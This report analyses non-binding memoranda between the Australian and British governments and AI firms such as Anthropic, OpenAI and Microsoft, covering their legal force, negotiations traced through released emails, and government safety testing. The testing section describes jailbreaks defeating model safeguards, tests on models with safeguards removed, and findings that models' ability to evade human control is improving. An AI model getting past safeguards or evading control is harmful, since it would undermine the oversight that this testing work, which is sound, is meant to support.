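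The classic English case is *The Amphitrite* (1921). During the First World War, British officials assured the Swedish owners of a ship that she could leave Britain again if she arrived with approved cargo. The government later refused to let her go, and the owners sued. Mr Justice Rowlatt held that the assurance was not an enforceable contract, because a government cannot tie its future executive action in that way. In Australia, Justice Mason restated the principle in *Ansett Transport Industries v Commonwealth* (1977): a government cannot use a contract to prevent itself from exercising a discretion that a statute gives it.

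Rowlatt accepted, however, that a government can bind itself by a commercial contract, and Microsoft's sales to Australian agencies rest on such contracts. Even then, as the High Court of Australia explained in the wool case, a court can give judgment against the government on a contract, but the winner cannot enforce the judgment unless Parliament has provided the funds.

If Australia had promised Anthropic five years without new AI rules, a court would not have held ministers to it, and Parliament could have legislated regardless. The memorandum's denial of any preference in "regulatory decisions" mostly restates the law, but it also helps the government answer claims that it prejudged a decision. A court can set aside an official decision if a fair-minded observer might think the official had already made up their mind, and a rival company could cite a warmly worded memorandum as evidence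 of that.

Procurement law is another reason. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. Australia's Commonwealth Procurement Rules require officials to treat potential suppliers equitably, and a supplier harmed by a breach of certain rules can ask the Federal Court for an injunction or compensation. A promise to favour Anthropic or OpenAI in future purchases would expose the government to such a claim. Grants raise a similar problem, although Anthropic had no Australian Government grants when it signed, according to the government's brief.

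The Australian wording is clear on this point. The equivalent sentence in the British memorandum with OpenAI, "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", is poor English. The drafters probably meant that the memorandum would neither help nor harm OpenAI in future government purchases.

A disclaimer does not make unequal treatment lawful, however. Under the British Act, a public body that consults suppliers before a purchase must make sure they gain no unfair advantage, and must exclude any supplier whose advantage it cannot otherwise remove. Australia and Anthropic intend to explore "practical opportunities to support adoption of priority use cases" in the public service. If officials and the company chose those uses together, and a department then wrote a tender around them, a competitor could complain about the tender regardless of the memorandum's wording. No supplier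 seems to have brought such a case over an AI memorandum.

### Legal effects that remain

#### Promises by the government

English courts sometimes hold a public authority to a promise that is not a contract, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a group of severely disabled patients that they could live in a home for as long as they chose, and then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power. To be enforceable, a promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification. Courts usually don't enforce political promises on large questions. When a campaigner argued in 2008 that the government had promised a referendum on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the High Court held that a promise of that kind was a matter for politics, not the courts.

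OpenAI would struggle to use this doctrine against the British government, because "may include" and "not legally binding" are the kind of qualification that defeats it. Patients or users of public services would have the same difficulty with the government's undertaking, in its memorandum with Anthropic, to "prioritize" public needs. The doctrine applies only to public authorities, so nobody could use it to hold Anthropic or OpenAI to their promises to the government.

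Australian courts give less protection. In *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990), the High Court of Australia refused to hold a government to its earlier policy on choosing magistrates, and in *Lam* (2003) several of its judges declined to follow the *Coughlan* approach. An official's promise can still affect the procedure that fairness requires, such as whether officials must hear from someone before they change course, but it does not entitle anyone to the promised result. In *WZARH* (2015), three of the judges called the idea of legitimate expectation unnecessary and unhelpful.

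Neither country's courts appear to have applied these doctrines to a government's promise about AI.

#### Promises by the company

A company's public statements carry more legal risk. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct "in trade or commerce", and a company can breach it without making a contract. Section 4 treats a statement about the future as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it, and the company has to produce some evidence that it had such grounds.

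Anthropic's announcement of the Australian memorandum shows how this would work. If the company never shared its findings with the AI Safety Institute or took part in joint evaluations, despite publicly saying it would, a complainant would first have to show that the announcement was part of Anthropic's trading activity and not a comment on public affairs. That seems arguable, since the same post promotes credits for start-ups and the new Sydney office. Anthropic would then have to show that it had reasonable grounds for the promise in March 2026, such as a plan and staff to carry it out. If it had such grounds but later changed its mind, the broken promise alone would not breach section 18.

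Anthropic could also point out that its post links to the full memorandum, which contains the disclaimer. OpenAI took less risk in Britain by calling its undertakings non-binding in its own announcement, because readers would have trouble claiming that the announcement had misled them on that point. The law probably doesn't apply to the ministers who praised the Australian deals, since it covers the federal government only where it carries on a business.

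Australian courts have punished companies over promises that no law had required them to make. In 2024 the Federal Court, applying the equivalent rules for financial services, ordered the pension fund Mercer Superannuation to pay A$11.3 million for marketing investment options as free of fossil fuel, alcohol and gambling companies when they were not. In October 2025 the Australian consumer regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that the company misled about 2.7 million subscribers when it added its Copilot AI assistant to their plans and raised the price. That claim concerns subscription choices, and no Australian court seems to have ruled on a promise about AI safety.

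American law matters because most frontier developers are American. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, treats a company's broken public promise as deceptive if it would mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has used this power most heavily on privacy. Facebook settled charges in 2011 that it had broken privacy promises to its users, and in 2019 it paid US$5 billion for breaching the resulting order. Section 5 can also cover statements to people abroad if important conduct took place in the United States, so a promise Anthropic made in San Francisco to Australians could in principle fall under it.

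The FTC has already acted on claims about AI products. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay US$193,000 after the agency alleged that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. But customers had bought that product relying on the claim. A promise to give a safety institute early access to a model has a much weaker connection to a sale, and no court has yet decided whether breaking such a promise would deceive consumers. Individuals can't bring the case themselves, because only the agency can sue under section 5.

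Britain's consumer regulator gained stronger powers in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair practices towards consumers, without going to court first. It does not appear to have used these powers against a company over an undertaking in an AI memorandum.

#### Money spent in reliance

Someone who spends money because of a promise can occasionally recover even without a contract. In *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988), a landowner knocked down one building and started another for a retailer, which let the work go on while privately reconsidering the lease. The High Court of Australia held the retailer to the deal. Cameron lost the same argument about her farm because she knew that the paper she had signed did not bind either side. A company that built a data centre after signing a memorandum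 like Australia's would be closer to Cameron's position, because it would have signed a statement that the document has no legal effect. This argument, too, has not been tested in any dispute over an AI memorandum.

#### Binding documents alongside

A non-binding memorandum can exist alongside binding agreements. In *Rose and Frank*, the House of Lords refused to enforce the general arrangement but held that Crompton had to honour the orders it had already accepted, because each was a separate contract of sale. Cirrus and Hawker Pacific signed two confidentiality agreements while discussing work for which they never made a contract. The British memorandum with OpenAI allows for this, since the parties state that it is "without prejudice to any binding agreements".

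AI companies' binding agreements with governments are usually supply contracts and confidentiality deeds. A deed is a formal document that binds a party even if it receives nothing in return, so it would not fail for lack of an exchange, as the Australian memorandum would. Australia used a confidentiality deed in its negotiations. When a deed like this accompanies a non-binding memorandum, the company may have no legal duty to share safety information, while officials who receive any have a legal duty to keep it secret. Courts routinely enforce confidentiality agreements, though no public judgment seems to concern one between a government and a frontier developer.

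### Publication and parliamentary scrutiny

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. The Act defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding under international law. A memorandum with an AI company such as OpenAI does not meet this definition, because the company is not a state and the document is not binding, so the government does not have to lay it before Parliament.

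In Australia, parliamentary review of treaties is a policy that governments have followed since 1996, not a statutory requirement. Ministers table each treaty in both houses with an analysis of the national interest, usually for 15 or 20 sitting days, and the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties examines it. The policy does not cover non-binding documents or deals with companies.

Even memoranda between governments fall outside these procedures. In 2022 the United Kingdom used a memorandum with Rwanda to set up its plan to send asylum seekers there. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee criticised the government for making such an important arrangement in a form that avoided parliamentary scrutiny.

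Neither country requires departments to publish memoranda with companies. Before the Anthropic signing, Australian Government officials told the head of the industry department that the text would go on its website, but this was voluntary. By contrast, Australian departments must report contracts worth A$10,000 or more on a public website, generally within 42 days. This requirement did not apply to the memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft.

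Members of either parliament can question ministers about a memorandum or call officials before a committee, and the Australian Senate can order the government to produce documents. Ministers sometimes refuse such orders, arguing that disclosure would harm the public interest.

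## Why governments and companies sign, and how the terms are negotiated

The public usually sees only the final text of a memorandum and has to guess who asked for what. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic is easier to study because the industry department, the Treasury and the prime minister's department have released emails and briefs about it under freedom of information law. Officials blacked out much of this material, but enough remains to follow the talks from the first meetings to the signing.

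### How Australia and Anthropic agreed on a text

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025. The released papers do not record what they discussed. By November the company was discussing a "collaborative arrangement" with officials. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that a deputy secretary followed up one conversation by sending Anthropic the name of the official responsible for copyright reform. Copyright was therefore part of the contact from early on, although the memorandum does not mention it.

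On 1 December, a day before the government published its National AI Plan, an adviser to Tim Ayres sent Anthropic an advance copy. The adviser also mentioned a chat about "the MOU" from a couple of weeks earlier, according to ministerial emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). So the talks had begun before the government announced its policy of seeking such arrangements. The advance copy was probably only a courtesy, since the company had less than a day to read a finished document.

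By early February the government and Anthropic had nearly agreed on a text. On the evening of 3 February an industry official asked at least seven other departments and agencies to raise any objections to "the final drafts" by the end of 5 February, according to an email that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) released. On 6 February an adviser to Charlton told Anthropic that the government had "accepted your changes with only two minor exceptions" and was testing an extra paragraph, 5.3. In the signed memorandum, paragraph 5.3 covers the use of AI in the public service, so the government seems to have proposed the paragraph most likely to bring Anthropic government work.

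Days later the adviser reported "in-principle support across the system". She worried that announcing the memorandum at that month's AI summit in India would get little attention, and suggested waiting for Amodei's visit to Australia in late March. The two sides had agreed on most of the wording about seven weeks before they signed.

Charlton met Amodei on 18 February, during the Indian summit. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) has released part of Charlton's brief, including four points under "What we want". Officials wanted Anthropic to make major investments that would add to the energy grid. They wanted Charlton to ask whether the company would make the same promises in Australia that it had made in the United States on grid costs, new power generation and local communities. They also wanted him to find out what problems it had with Australian copyright law, and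 to seek a commitment to work with Australia on frontier AI safety. The department blacked out everything under the next heading, "What they want".

The government reopened the text in March. Simon Writer, the senior official leading the talks, asked Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the data centre expectations, which the government had not yet published. They agreed to meet at 9.30 am on 12 March. At 9.36 am one of Writer's colleagues was still approving a plan to let him share the draft expectations "at his discretion", according to emails the Australian Government released. Officials then hurriedly prepared a copy with "for MOU discussions" in its file name.

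A note of the meeting in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026) records a commitment to send Anthropic the draft, but gives no date for sending it. No released email confirms that the draft arrived before the government published the expectations on 23 March. However, officials recorded that they had consulted the company while developing the expectations. Treasurer Jim Chalmers later said the government had factored the expectations into the agreement, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government*.

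On 13 March Writer sent Anthropic an updated memorandum and a confidentiality deed. The deed's purpose is not public, but it may have been meant to protect the draft expectations, Anthropic's investment plans or both. No released paper confirms that the parties signed it.

Writer sent a version of the memorandum marked "Final" on 25 March, along with a copy showing the changes, and Anthropic replied the next day. The department then asked Ayres to approve the text by 29 March so that he could sign on the 30th. He and Amodei signed on 1 April, the day of a meeting with the prime minister that officials had scheduled for twenty minutes.

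Paragraph 3.3, on the data centre expectations, is the firmest undertaking in the memorandum. Officials pressed for it in March, which was probably a good time to ask because Anthropic had an executive visit planned and a public announcement to protect. It is harder to say what Anthropic gained from the changes the government accepted in February, because the department has not released a marked-up draft.

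A "February 2026" draft appears in the released emails only as an attachment name. The same file contains an unsigned memorandum, but it is undated and cannot safely be treated as the February draft, so comparing it with the signed text would not show what changed.

### What governments want from a memorandum

#### Investment

In the brief for the signing day, officials again gave ministers a list under "What we want". The first point was to encourage "Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia in line with our national interest." The other two were to recognise the signing and to reinforce the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Safety is not named on the list, although it was on the February list and is one of the subjects of the memorandum.

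Officials also said the memorandum would show the world's leading AI companies that Australia was an attractive place to invest. They described it as a "head agreement", and Treasury (2026) officials told Chalmers that it created an "umbrella" for more detailed arrangements. A short text that leaves the details for later is enough for a government whose first aim is to send a signal to investors.

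The government took much the same approach with Microsoft. Ministers' key messages for meetings with the two companies were nearly identical, including the line that Australia wanted "an enduring collaboration". The prime minister's talking points for Microsoft were more explicit about the bargain. Australia offered land, clean energy and stability, and "in return" it wanted developers to support the energy transition, use water responsibly and invest in local skills, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting with Microsoft Chairman and CEO* (2026).

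#### Technical knowledge

Frontier developers know things about their models that officials cannot easily learn elsewhere. In their brief on Microsoft, Australian officials wrote that working with the company would help the AI Safety Institute keep regulators and policymakers up to date. Their agenda for an hour-long technical discussion with Anthropic set aside fifteen minutes for how the company evaluates and monitors its models, and another fifteen for its work with governments, including how it would report a crisis that threatened public safety. That is little time for these subjects, but it gave officials a chance to question the people who do the work.

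The Treasury was already relying on Anthropic's data. In Chalmers's brief, officials used the company's Economic Index to report that Australia ranked seventh of 116 countries for use of Claude. Only Anthropic holds the conversations behind that ranking, so the Treasury could not have checked it independently.

#### Little power over foreign companies

Australian law can regulate Anthropic's sales and buildings in Australia, but it has much less control over how the company trains a model in California. In February, officials told Charlton to "ask whether" Anthropic would extend its American promises, which is consistent with that limited control.

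Australia has more leverage on some subjects than on others. According to the Treasury's brief, foreign investors need government approval before they start certain businesses, such as those that process critical data for the government. Officials planned to consider the data centre expectations when screening investments, so a company that wants to build in Australia has a practical reason to follow paragraph 3.3. The government has no similar approval to withhold if Anthropic neglects the technical exchanges on safety in paragraph 2.1.

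#### Speed

The Microsoft memorandum shows how quickly a government can sign. On 14 April 2026 an official wrote that the industry department was in "the initial stages" of discussing a memorandum like Anthropic's, according to emails that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) released. Ayres signed nine days later, in time for Satya Nadella's visit. In those nine days, the industry department consulted ten departments and two other agencies.

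A model text and the choice of subjects both helped the two sides agree quickly. The official expected little disagreement over safety, because Microsoft was "forward leaning" on the wording, or over skills, because the company had already done so much training. Ministers had a document to sign during the visit, partly because Microsoft was already doing much of what it promised.

#### No budget or bill

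A government can sign a non-binding memorandum without the parliamentary vote a new law needs or the money a grant or tax break needs. The prime minister's papers on the Microsoft memorandum list its financial implications as "Nil" (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026). Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, saw this as a weakness. According to Wong and Shteyman in *'Better world'*, he urged Australia to put real funding into AI instead of relying on a memorandum that isn't legally binding.

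#### Room to deal with rivals

Australia negotiated with several companies at once. Officials arranged to meet OpenAI on 17 November 2025, the same week they spoke to Anthropic. The February request for other departments' objections concerned "MOUs with leading AI companies". On 18 February Charlton was due to see OpenAI at 2.30 pm and Amodei at 3 pm. In the closing note of the Anthropic memorandum, the parties confirm that Australia can make similar arrangements with other companies.

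Britain kept the same freedom when it signed with OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* points out that the British government could still take a deal on Claude if Anthropic offered one. The AI market changes quickly, so officials who promised one company exclusive treatment could soon regret it. But a company has less to gain from offering something valuable to a government that keeps more of this freedom.

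### What companies want from a memorandum

#### A way into the market

Anthropic said that its Sydney office reflected strong demand from Australian and New Zealand businesses. Its staff planned the April visit around both customers and politicians, with a "Futures Forum" at Parliament House to demonstrate its models. Charlton's adviser had offered ministers' quotes for the office announcement. The prime minister's presence on signing day is a valuable endorsement for a company with few staff in the country, particularly with cautious customers such as banks.

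Anthropic was also in a dispute with its own government. The Trump administration had cut ties in February after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, and Anthropic had sued, according to the Treasury's brief. A warm reception in Canberra therefore probably meant more to the company than it would have a year earlier. The dispute can't have been the original reason for the memorandum, though, because the talks began in 2025.

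The ministers' brief from the prime minister's department records another motive. Anthropic had told the government that Australia was "high on its list" of places to build data centres, because it wanted to build in democratic countries outside the United States that shared its values.

#### Public-sector customers

Officials describe the Australian Government as one of Microsoft's largest government customers in the world. Their purchasing agreement for 2019–20 to 2025–26 was worth A$1.24 billion. The government announced the next agreement on 26 February 2026, before the April talks on the memorandum, so Microsoft didn't need the memorandum to win that contract. It more likely wanted to protect a good relationship and encourage agencies to use more AI.

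Anthropic had more to gain because it was newer to the market. When it announced its Sydney office, it said that Australian businesses and government agencies often asked it for computing capacity inside the country, particularly where rules require them to keep data there. Paragraph 5.3 gives the company a reason to discuss such needs with the public service before agencies invite bids.

#### Standing with ministers

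Besides asking for a signing ceremony, Anthropic invited Ayres and Charlton to dinner on 31 March and suggested bringing its chief economist if they wanted to discuss jobs. It also proposed a private briefing where members of Parliament could question Amodei candidly, and asked whether Charlton might support a public event at Parliament House. Charlton's office said he probably couldn't attend the dinner and offered a half-hour meeting instead.

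Friendly relations can also help a company in trouble with a regulator, but there is no sign that Microsoft tried to use them that way. Australia's consumer regulator was suing the company over subscription prices while officials negotiated the memorandum. Officials told the prime minister that, as far as they knew, Microsoft had not raised the case in those talks. They advised him to say, if it came up, that he respected the regulator's independence and could not comment.

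#### A voice in rules on copyright and energy

In Australia, a company generally needs the copyright holder's permission to train a model on protected work. In October 2025 the government ruled out an exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. A later consultation on other options drew 57 submissions, according to the Treasury. Anthropic did not make one but pursued the subject in meetings.

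On 4 March Anthropic asked ministers' staff for a call about "issues related to model training". An adviser to Ayres proposed using part of the meeting already scheduled for 12 March to discuss the memorandum, and the company agreed. Later that month, in the same email exchange as the final drafts, Writer offered Anthropic a meeting on copyright and said he would invite the Attorney-General's officials.

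In their brief, Treasury officials warned Chalmers that Anthropic would describe its investment in model development and data centres as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", the Deccan Chronicle reported. The company did not ask for an exemption but wanted to know how to deal with a "long tail" of small copyright holders who are hard to identify, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*, a trade press summary of the *Australian Financial Review*'s reporting.

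Anthropic took part in consultation on the data centre expectations before the public saw them. In return, officials recorded, it would extend its American promise on power costs to Australia. Companies can benefit from clear expectations as well as weak ones, because a developer that knows what a government wants can plan for it.

#### OpenAI's programme for countries

OpenAI now has a standard offer for governments, OpenAI for Countries, which covers data centres, training and support for local start-ups. According to emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released, the company planned to launch the Australian version with ministers on 5 December 2025, and its staff sent ministers' offices draft announcements and a running order for the event. OpenAI called the Australian programme the first of its kind in the Asia-Pacific region.

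The memorandum in the Australian package was with NEXTDC, a data centre operator, not with the federal government. OpenAI's partners on training were three large employers, and venture capital firms were to help with its start-up programme. Chile, by contrast, signed a memorandum with OpenAI. A government memorandum seems to be useful to OpenAI when it enters a country, but not essential. The company had already received publicity from a minister without one in August 2025, when the New South Wales innovation minister supplied a quote for the announcement of its Sydney office.

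### Whether closeness buys influence

Critics worry that a government that depends on a company's tools, investment and goodwill will regulate it less strictly. When Britain signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, Engadget argued that regulators who came to depend on the company's products would be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions, and suggested that cooperating early could at least win OpenAI a better deal later.

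In Australia the dispute has centred on copyright. David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged that the cabinet was considering a copyright exception in exchange for at least A$50 billion of data centre investment and a fund for the creative industries. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal". The government and the ministers he named rejected his account as inaccurate, according to The Lawyer Mag. Eighteen media and creative organisations had already opposed reopening the copyright rules. The Lawyer Mag also described the cabinet as split, with Ayres and Charlton, who negotiated the Anthropic memorandum, more open to the investment case than the attorney-general and the arts minister.

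However, ministers' views on copyright don't reliably predict who signs memoranda. Tony Burke, the arts minister reported to favour protecting copyright holders, is also home affairs minister and was responsible for the second Microsoft memorandum. In *New partnership with Microsoft to strengthen Australia's digital resilience*, he called it a "landmark agreement".

Supporters of close contact reply that officials will write poor rules for technology they don't understand. Companies hold the test results, know how their data centres use power, and can explain which proposed duties are practical. Officials can listen to a company without believing everything it says. In its brief to Chalmers, for example, the Treasury rejected Anthropic's claim that American law on copyright and AI training was settled, citing 81 lawsuits then under way. It also advised him to encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating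 licences with large copyright holders under the existing law.

The emails also give critics some support. Anthropic discussed model training in time set aside for the memorandum, and could comment privately on the draft expectations. Copyright holders were consulted through the government's Copyright and AI Reference Group, of which Anthropic was not a member. But that consultation was formal, with written submissions, whereas outsiders can read only fragments of the record of Anthropic's meetings. The released papers on the expectations concern Anthropic, so they do not show whether environmental groups or people living near data centres had the same opportunity to comment.

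There is less evidence that this access changed policy. In March 2026, after signing memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the British government announced that it was moving away from its preferred plan for a copyright exception that would have helped AI developers. The Australian government ruled out such an exception before it signed its memorandum with Anthropic, and its officials were still defending licensing when Amodei arrived. But Charlton said just before the signing that copyright law was "not working" in the age of AI, and suggested that the government was looking at changes. He might have reached that view without meeting Anthropic, since other technology companies were making the same case.

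The claim that memoranda delay regulation is harder to test. On 2 December 2025, four months before it signed with Anthropic, the Australian Government announced that it would rely mainly on existing laws to manage AI risks. The memorandum therefore cannot have caused that decision, although the government was already talking to the company by then. Anthropic also fits the critics' claim poorly, because Amodei used his visit to stress the importance of regulating AI. A company that wants some rules may still lobby against others, and the memorandum gives it a friendly setting for both.

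Perhaps a more immediate problem is that one company's cooperation covers only its own models. Walsh said that making Anthropic's models safe "won't be good enough" unless the models of Google, OpenAI and others are safe too. A government that signs with the most willing company might think it has dealt with safety and put off the harder work of dealing with the other companies.

### What the released papers leave out

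Under Australian freedom of information law, officials must weigh the public interest before they withhold internal advice or ordinary business information, but they need not do so when release would breach a legal duty to keep a company's information confidential. A confidentiality deed can make such a duty easier to prove, so if Australia and Anthropic signed theirs, it may affect what the public can learn long after the talks have ended.

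| What officials withheld | Main reasons they gave | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two points under "What they want" in the April brief | Internal deliberation | What else Anthropic wanted from the meeting |
| Most of the notes of the 12 March meeting | Internal deliberation, confidential information | What each side asked for on data centres and model training |
| Most of the advice to Ayres on approving the text | Internal deliberation, legal advice, commercial and confidential information | Which risks officials saw, and whether they objected to any paragraph |
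| The "Sensitivities" section of the April brief | International relations | Whether officials worried about Anthropic's dispute with the US government |
| Many pages of exchanges with OpenAI | Confidential and commercially valuable information | Whether Australia offered OpenAI similar terms |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company will not discuss where it may build a data centre if its rivals can read the notes, and officials need to be able to give ministers blunt advice. However, officials redacted the same material inconsistently. The prime minister's department released the sentence in the April brief about Australia being "high on its list" for data centres, but the industry department's copies omit it. The industry department also removed words from the subject line of an email thread in one file but left them visible in another, which is how the public knows about the confidentiality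 deed.

These differences let readers fill some gaps by comparing files, and suggest that officials sometimes withheld more than they needed to. The most important gap remains, because officials released what the government wanted from Anthropic in February and April but blacked out most of what they believed Anthropic wanted from the government. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company asked for a favour.

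On the day of the signing, reporters could watch Amodei's fireside chat at Parliament House, but staff stopped news photographers at the door, Wong and Shteyman reported. Anthropic declined to comment on the ban.

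## What governments obtain on safety testing and information

Governments that sign memoranda often hope to learn more about the companies' models. They learn most by testing the models, and a company can agree to tests without signing a memorandum with a ministry. The United States and Britain have the longest record of testing. Their safety institutes have tested dozens of models, some before public release, but they could test unreleased models only when companies chose to share them.

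### From a memorandum to a test

| Step | Who decides | Who can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | A ministry and the company | Either side |
| Testing agreement | The safety institute and the company | Either side |
| Access to a model | The company, which chooses the model, the version and the date | The company, sometimes because its own government asks it to |
| Evaluation | The institute, which chooses the tests | The company, by ending access |
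| Private findings | The institute | The institute, for example if a result is classified |
| Response to the findings | The company | The company, which can release the model regardless |
| Publication | The institute and the company, each for its own report | Either side can say nothing |

In the United States, the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, were memoranda, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute was promised access but had no right to it.

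In Britain, the ministry signs the memorandum, and the AI Security Institute makes its own arrangements with companies. The institute doesn't appear to have published its testing agreements, so outsiders cannot check how much notice a company has to give before a release or how much time the testers get.

Which version of a model testers receive matters as much as when they receive it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a pathogen, and often add filters that block such answers. If testers receive only the finished product, a refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. None of the five British and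 Australian memoranda examined earlier mentions this kind of access.

Most tests measure either a model's abilities or the strength of its safeguards. To measure abilities, testers give the model biology questions, hacking challenges or long computer tasks, and compare its scores with those of human experts and earlier models. They test safeguards with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer a request it should refuse.

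The testers then tell the company what they found. In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements, though the companies did not have to act on it.

### What American testers have obtained

The first public results came from joint work with Britain. In November 2024 the two institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release in October. The American testers found that it solved 32.5% of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in their comparison solved 35%. On the British testers' own tasks, the model completed 90% of those pitched at a technically skilled non-expert and 36% of those pitched at an apprentice in cyber security. Jailbreaks got past the tested safeguards in most cases.

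A month later the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the same 40 challenges. Both reports appeared after the models were on sale, and the testers warned that their time and resources had been limited. The reports were still unusually informative, because they named each model, described the tests and gave scores that other researchers could compare.

The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick criticised regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work of testing models for risks in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons remained largely the same. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft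 and xAI signed in May 2026, Tom's Hardware counted all five major American frontier developers as participants, though its list omits Meta.

NIST said in the May announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had not released. Under the agreements, CAISI can test in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. That probably makes the tests more useful to the security services, but the public has seen few results. One of the longest published reports, from September 2025, covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them.

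A second American arrangement followed on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review. The administration had proposed a 90-day review period but cut it to 30 days after postponing a signing ceremony over concerns about competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as the agencies that were to set a classified threshold for which models qualify, a group that does not include CAISI.

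By July the administration was negotiating with the companies over voluntary standards for releases. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access to a new model in the United States and abroad, according to Stan (2026), *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. The White House finalised its testing framework by the beginning of August but has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

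Meanwhile CAISI has weakened. In the spring of 2026, White House officials forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor left within months. The centre is allocated US$10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). By then the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

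### What British testers have obtained

The British institute began with a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, calls the institute a template for others.

In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models since late 2023. On average, the latest models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The testers could still jailbreak every model, but doing so took 40 times longer than it once had, MLex reported, and the models' capabilities for evading human control were improving. The longer time suggests that safeguards can improve when companies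 work on them. However, the report mostly describes trends, so it doesn't show whether a particular company's latest model is safe.

The institute reported more directly on Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It found Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before, and estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, the UK government shared these findings with business leaders in an open letter. This is one of the clearest public benefits of the testing, since companies could use the warning to strengthen their defences.

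Private findings may matter more. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. He did not give an exact number or say how serious they were.

The companies have supported part of his account. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. That same month, Anthropic described redesigning part of its safeguards after the testers found a jailbreak that worked across many requests. Both companies benefit from appearing open to scrutiny, but their statements are more believable because they revealed flaws in the companies' own products.

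### What the memoranda added

In both countries, testing preceded the memoranda. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute unreleased models in 2024, before either signed a memorandum with the ministry. The UK government acknowledges this earlier testing in its 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which refers to "expanding the existing partnership". Google DeepMind gave the institute Gemini 3 before the model's release in November 2025 and signed its memorandum the following month.

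| Memorandum | What testing already provided | What the memorandum added on safety |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | Tests of unreleased models from 2024 | A statement that the collaboration will continue |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Tests of unreleased models from 2024 | A possible programme for sharing technical information |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | A test of Gemini 3 before release | A written promise of "priority technical access" for a 36-month term |
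| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | No known tests | A first written basis for exchanges with a new institute |
| Australia–Microsoft, April 2026 | No known tests | The same, plus research on people's reliance on AI |

The Google DeepMind memorandum is probably the most valuable in itself, because a minister can quote the promise of priority access if the company withholds a model. OpenAI and the ministry do not appear to have reported whether they set up the information-sharing programme.

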